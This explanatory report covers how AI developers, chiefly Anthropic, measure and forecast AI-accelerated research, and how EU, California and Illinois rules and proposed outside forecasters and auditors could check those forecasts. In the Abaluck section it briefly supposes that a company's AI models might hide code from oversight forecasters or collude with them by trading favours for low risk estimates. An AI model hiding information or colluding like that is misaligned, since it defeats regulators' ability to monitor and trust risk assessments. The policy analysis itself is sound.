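METR then examined the acceleration directly by studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees from mid-August to late October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought AI caused most of the acceleration.

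The interval includes two, so the scores alone do not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The estimate also depends on which models it includes. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had put the acceleration at about 1.7 in an earlier system card, and that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

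Including unreleased models gives a more current picture, but older and newer models need the same treatment. Suppose a new model scores 24 points more than one released a year earlier. If the developer dates the new model to the end of its training, three months before release, but the old one to its release, the gain appears to have taken nine months, and the pace rises from 24 points a year to 32. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports a related caveat from METR that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look larger. The acceleration might also be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

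Employees using the most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is far too little to double the pace of progress according to Anthropic's April calculation, yet the measured pace had nearly doubled. The calculation may have underestimated how much staff productivity speeds up progress, or something besides staff productivity may have contributed.

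METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, which covered models as of 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low but thought it plausible they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reported that leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's statement was literally true, but readers of the public report could not have known how close the number was to two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

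In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) read METR's later findings differently and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR, but she was giving her own opinion and did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

### Meeting the threshold by forecast

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Zinner compared three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

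In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an acceleration that the company either observes or expects. Including expected acceleration makes sense because test scores show faster progress only after the research has happened, so a company that waits for them may prepare its safeguards too late.

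But a forecast makes the judgement much harder to check, because the baseline is already an estimate of what would have happened without AI, and the forecast is a second estimate. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models.

DTE's forecast let it avoid pollution controls, whereas Anthropic's forecast brings it closer to additional obligations. Anthropic's incentives are still mixed, because investors may welcome faster research even when a prospectus presents it as a risk. The practical consequences are also unclear, because the policy's requirement for outside review applies to reports on models that cross the threshold, and Anthropic based its decision on models that do not yet exist. The company said it was still evaluating the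 implications.

### The developer's advantage

There is a strong case that only the developer can judge well whether AI has sped up AI research. It knows what its unreleased models can do, which ideas improved them and who had those ideas. Thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it saw the data.

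Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that outsiders struggle to tell how fast AI research is going because most of it happens inside the leading companies (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He acknowledged that redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the speedup would help other developers go faster too. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

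A company with the best data may still misread it or be slow to read it correctly, as Anthropic's admission on 2 November shows. Such a company also need not choose the baseline alone. METR worked from Anthropic's figures and still disagreed with the company's account of the August evidence. But METR needed Anthropic's permission to see those figures, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves, so readers have no settled expert view to defer to.

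The argument for secrecy is stronger for the techniques that made research faster than for the baseline. In April, Anthropic published its past pace and two possible break dates for Mythos Preview. It could do the same for its November decision without explaining how its researchers achieved the gains.

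## Rules and proposals for checking AI developers' forecasts

Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research, but it kept the forecast behind that decision private. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must give a regulator forecasts of when their models will become more dangerous. US state laws mostly concern what developers say about risk and whether they follow their own policies. Neither approach stops a developer from choosing a convenient forecast. One economist has proposed having outsiders make the forecasts instead.

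### Forecasts under the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and limit systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks or humans losing control of a model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but for developers who sign, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code, according to the Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*.

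Under the code, a developer divides each main risk into tiers based on what a model can do. It must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must justify it and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission's AI Office receives the unredacted document containing the estimate within five business days of the document's approval. Whenever the developer updates the document, it must record how and why in a changelog.

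Suppose a developer estimates a 60% chance of reaching the next cyberattack tier by the end of 2027 and later lowers this to 30%. The AI Office would have both figures and an explanation. It would not automatically see the drafts, so if engineers had first proposed 80%, it might never learn this. It can ask for records of "key decisions" in the developer's risk assessment, but the code does not specify whether choosing between two internal forecasts counts as a key decision.

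The code also has no direct penalty for a bad forecast. Signatories agreed that what they tell the AI Office about future developments is "subject to change", so a developer whose model arrives a year earlier than forecast has probably not broken the code for that reason alone. But developers must leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must account for how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer that had repeatedly expected dangerous abilities too late should therefore leave a wider margin.

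Outsiders see much less than the AI Office does. A developer may have to publish a summary, but it can remove sensitive information first. OpenAI's public summary defines its risk tiers but does not estimate when its models will reach them. The AI Office may have those estimates, but independent researchers cannot check them against what happens.

CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that signatories and the Commission have discussed combining companies' estimates into a single view of the industry. Averaging would reduce honest errors that point in different directions, but not a bias that all the companies share. If three developers privately expect to reach a tier in 2027, 2028 and 2029, and each adds a year to the date it reports, the average moves from 2028 to 2029.

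A regulator could learn more from the assumptions behind a forecast than from the date it gives. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven assumptions behind forecasts of dangerous abilities, including that weaker warning signs appear first and that they appear early enough for someone to act. Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to publish and defend these assumptions, outside experts to review the answers, and development to stop if the justification was inadequate. Since they thought several of the assumptions could not yet be justified, that rule might have stopped most advanced AI development at once. A regulator unwilling to go that far could still use the list.

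### Which models can serve as a baseline

The code also covers baselines. A developer can skip some duties for a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must either be older than the code or have passed a full risk assessment, and the developer must know its design, abilities and safeguards well. The code assumes that developers know their own models this well, but few competitors would share that much information, so a developer will rarely be able to use a competitor's model as the reference.

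The new model must not score more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant tests. The developer may, however, disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk. These gains could still add up, because a model that passes a full assessment can become the reference for the next one.

The code uses a weaker baseline for security. A developer need not follow the code's security measures for a model less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Each powerful model released for download therefore exempts more models. This exemption is reasonable for preventing theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one.

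At a July 2026 meeting, the AI Office also discussed clauses that let developers respond to rivals' unsafe models. It said developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

### False statements in California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, prohibits developers of the most powerful ("frontier") AI models from making "materially false or misleading statements" about catastrophic risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about their safety frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances (DLA Piper, 2025).

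This prohibition mainly covers present facts, including what a company currently believes. Suppose a company's staff put the chance of crossing a capability threshold next year at 60%, and the company publicly calls it "very unlikely". An internal email could show that the statement was false when the company made it. But if the staff produced five defensible forecasts, ranging from 10% to 60%, and the company published the lowest, it could argue that the figure was reasonable, and a regulator would need evidence of why the company chose it.

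The same applies to baselines. A company that gives the wrong score for an older model has made a false statement. If it gives the right score but picks an unusually weak older model, the question is whether the comparison misleads. Anthropic's August statement about an acceleration of less than a factor of two would be a difficult case, because it was literally true but readers could not tell how close the figure was to two.

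Large developers must also publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose any outside evaluators' involvement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). About every three months, they must send a state agency their assessments of risks from using models internally, which the agency receives as confidential summaries, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A summary can state a probability without showing how the company arrived at it.

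The same analysis records that legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The stricter duties begin at roughly $500 million in annual revenue, and a single maximum penalty is 0.2% of that amount. The penalty is unlikely to deter a company of that size if a misleading forecast saves it a month's delay to a major product, although the company may worry more about the publicity.

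A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the prohibition encourages companies to avoid discussing catastrophic risk. The concern is fair for interviews and voluntary forecasts. Large developers have to publish their frameworks and assessments, so they cannot stay completely silent, but they can make these documents vague.

### Audits in Illinois

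California's earlier proposals included third-party audits, but the final law did not, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year from 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

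According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Illinois law requires each developer to have a framework covering risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance and the internal use of models. The auditor checks compliance, which mostly concerns present and past facts. If a developer commits in its framework to making a forecast every six months with a written list of assumptions, the auditor can check that it made one. But the auditor may have no forecast to check if the framework doesn't require one, so a developer can make its audit easier by promising less.

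The audits should still produce better evidence than California's summaries. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reports that developers must keep unredacted audit reports while a model is in use and for five years afterwards, publish redacted versions, and send copies to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. An investigator could compare what an auditor saw in 2028 with what the company claimed in 2030. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws together amount to a national standard because developers operate the same models in every state.

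### Abaluck's outside forecasters

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, June 2026) proposed that a government agency or its contractor make the forecasts. The agency or contractor would build several AI forecasters and give them read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes at every leading AI company. Each forecaster would separately estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company's current and planned research continued. A high enough estimate would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in developing frontier models. Inspectors would then investigate, and work would resume only if the estimated risk of resuming fell.

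Many existing rules act when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability. Abaluck worries that tests may miss the ability or detect it only after the danger has begun. A forecast could give earlier warning, but only if everyone agrees exactly what it predicts. His example is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by 1 June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 before June 2028 without extra biological safeguards. The incident counts only if access to GPT-7 was a necessary cause or a substantial contributing factor.

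He wants the forecasters to pass three checks before anyone relies on them:

- They should use their inside information to beat public forecasts of ordinary events, such as the release dates of models and the scores of unreleased ones.
- They should correctly forecast developments related to catastrophic risk, such as models' performance in biology laboratories or their success at persuading people to take costly actions.
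- On both kinds of question, they should beat prediction markets and superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records.

For the second check, Abaluck suggests building on an Anthropic test. In that test, Claude Mythos Preview made code for training a small neural network run about 52 times as fast, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. Researchers could repeat the test with larger models and see whether the forecasters predict the speedups.

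As of June, the best language models were about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than superforecasters, according to Abaluck's analysis of ForecastBench, a public forecasting test. He therefore recommends adding superforecasters' predictions to those of AI forecasters until the AI forecasters match them in accuracy. People had answered only the July 2024 questions, so he compared them with newer models indirectly, using two older models whose results overlapped with both.

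Companies would have a reason to hide bad news. Abaluck proposes punishing deliberate concealment that seriously impairs oversight with large civil penalties, loss of permission to train or release frontier models, and criminal charges under existing laws on false statements and obstruction. Regular audits would check that the forecasters receive complete information. Losing that permission would deter a company far more than a $1 million penalty, but investigators would still have to find the missing records and show that someone withheld them deliberately.

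A company's models might also hide code from the forecasters, and Abaluck doubts that anyone can prevent this entirely. The models might even collude with the forecasters, for instance by offering something in return for a low estimate. Abaluck suggests using several forecasters with different origins, keeping their identities secret from the companies, and raising an alarm if any communication occurs.

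Another weakness is that companies would still write the research plans the forecasts depend on. A company could describe a small training run, receive a low risk estimate and then expand the run. The regulator could limit this by authorising only the run that the forecasters assessed. The proposal already requires permission for training runs above a set level of forecast risk, so this would be a modest addition.

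Abaluck leaves the trigger level for later work. He regards a 10% chance of human extinction within a year as clearly unacceptable, but even a much lower probability could justify a pause. He also acknowledges that the forecasts lack a counterfactual. If the forecast risk of releasing a model as planned is 3%, a regulator knows that something may need to change, but not whether stricter screening of users would lower the risk to 0.5% or a pause would lower it only to 2.5%.

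### Rewarding accurate forecasts

If developers keep making their own forecasts, a regulator could grade them. The Brier score, which Abaluck uses to compare forecasters, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability, q, and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a forecast of 30% scores 0.49 or 0.09. Lower is better. If the true probability is p, the average score is

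p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the same whatever the forecaster reports, and the other is smallest when q = p. An honest forecast therefore gets the best average score, much as companies earned the most under Ofgem's menus when they forecast honestly.

That changes if a high figure is expensive for the developer. Suppose each unit of reported risk costs it s, measured on the same scale as the score. The developer then minimises

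(q − p)² + s·q

The sum is smallest at q = p − s/2, where 2(q − p) + s = 0, or at q = 0 if s/2 is larger than p.

For example, suppose a regulator fines a developer $10 million times its Brier score, and each percentage point of reported risk requires safeguards that cost $40,000. A report of 100% would require $4 million in safeguards, so s is 0.4. If the true risk is 30%, the developer expects to pay the least by reporting 10%.

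| Reported risk | Extra expected fine for misreporting | Cost of safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 20% | $0.1 million | $0.8 million | $0.9 million |
| 10% | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | $0.8 million |
| 0% | $0.9 million | $0 | $0.9 million |

Because nobody can know the outcome in advance, the developer should expect $2.1 million in fines whatever it reports. The table leaves this amount out. The regulator could reduce the understatement to one percentage point by raising the fine to $200 million times the score. But then even an honest developer would expect to pay $42 million, unless the regulator offset this with a fixed payment.

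A single trigger gives a developer an even stronger incentive to underreport risk. If any report of 10% or more leads to a pause, a developer that believes the risk is 12% can report 9.9%. Under the original fine, this raises its expected payment by only about $4,400. Abaluck's trigger avoids this problem because the developer does not make the forecast.

Scores are also poor at detecting false forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose the true risk is 1% a year, and one developer reports 1% while another reports zero. After ten years, there is about a 90% chance that no disaster has happened and the developer that reported zero has the better score. Under the original fine, reporting zero costs that developer only $1,000 a year on average and saves it $40,000 in safeguards. A different formula, the logarithmic score, puts no upper limit on the penalty for reporting zero if the disaster happens.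 But no company can pay an unlimited fine, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody able to collect one.

Developers also control some of the outcomes they forecast. Suppose a company's staff think there is an 80% chance that it will have a model in the next risk tier by 31 December, but the company reports 10%. Its managers then postpone the decisive test until January. The company scores 0.01, better than the 0.04 it would have scored by reporting 80% and reaching the tier by the deadline. If the managers postpone the model itself, the delay may make people safer, but the good score is still weak evidence of how well the company forecasts.

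Regulators also affect outcomes, because if a high forecast leads to a pause, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. Abaluck's checks on forecasts of more frequent events are a sensible response, but accuracy about release dates is weak evidence of accuracy about biological attacks. Barnett and Thiergart noted in 2024 that forecasts of AI abilities had no track record yet. They warned that there might be too few generations of models to establish one before the models became dangerous.

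### What auditors and embedded evaluators would see

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with continuing access to its staff and systems. The evaluator could see a forecast before anyone knows the result and watch how the forecast changes. In its roadmap, Anthropic promises a proposal on embedded evaluators by mid-December. METR's investigation of Anthropic's research pace came close to such an arrangement, and METR evidently saw some of the company's forecasts for future models, although it could not share them. A checker needs the earlier versions of a forecast and the alternatives the company rejected, as well as the current version.

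The European Commission's code requires signatories, after releasing a model, to give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards and any written reasoning the models produce. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These rules help evaluators check what a model can do now, but do not entitle them to see the developer's forecasts.

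Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should have much deeper access, including to training processes, governance records, staff and information about how a company allocates its computing power. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. They recommend the second, which relies less on companies' own statements, as a near-term goal for leading developers. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and they think the top two levels are not yet feasible. So for now, even a good audit might fail to detect a deliberately distorted forecast if the company had documented it carefully.

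Their paper does not focus on forecasts, but the access it describes would let an auditor check them. Governance records could show who changed a forecast date and when. Plans for computing power could show whether a company that publicly expects slow progress is preparing for faster progress. An easier step would be for developers to give an auditor a sealed, dated copy of each internal forecast when they make it. The auditor could later open the copies and check whether the published forecast matched the ones the company used for its own decisions.

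Cost is a weak argument against auditing the largest developers. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and a much smaller share for the market leaders. Finding enough qualified auditors may be harder. In June 2026, almost a year after the code appeared, the AI Office was still asking experts what qualifications and independence to require of outside evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

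Secrecy is a more serious objection. A research plan can reveal a technique worth billions, and Abaluck points out that a Claude model with access to OpenAI's code might let Anthropic copy it. He would run the forecasters on isolated computers that release only probabilities, and give the regulator sealed explanations. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements, and note that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. These measures would reduce the risk of leaks, but readers would still have to trust an auditor whose evidence they cannot see.

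That makes the auditor's independence especially important. In Illinois the developer hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to fund audits. They also want a separate body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from mandatory audits. This does not weaken the case for protecting auditors from pressure by the companies they check.

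Embedded evaluators may need even more protection, because they work beside the developer's staff every day and depend on their cooperation. If any date from 2027 to 2029 is defensible, an evaluator would have little basis for rejecting 2029 in a single report, like a fiscal council endorsing a growth forecast. A record of who proposed each date and why would make it easier to object.
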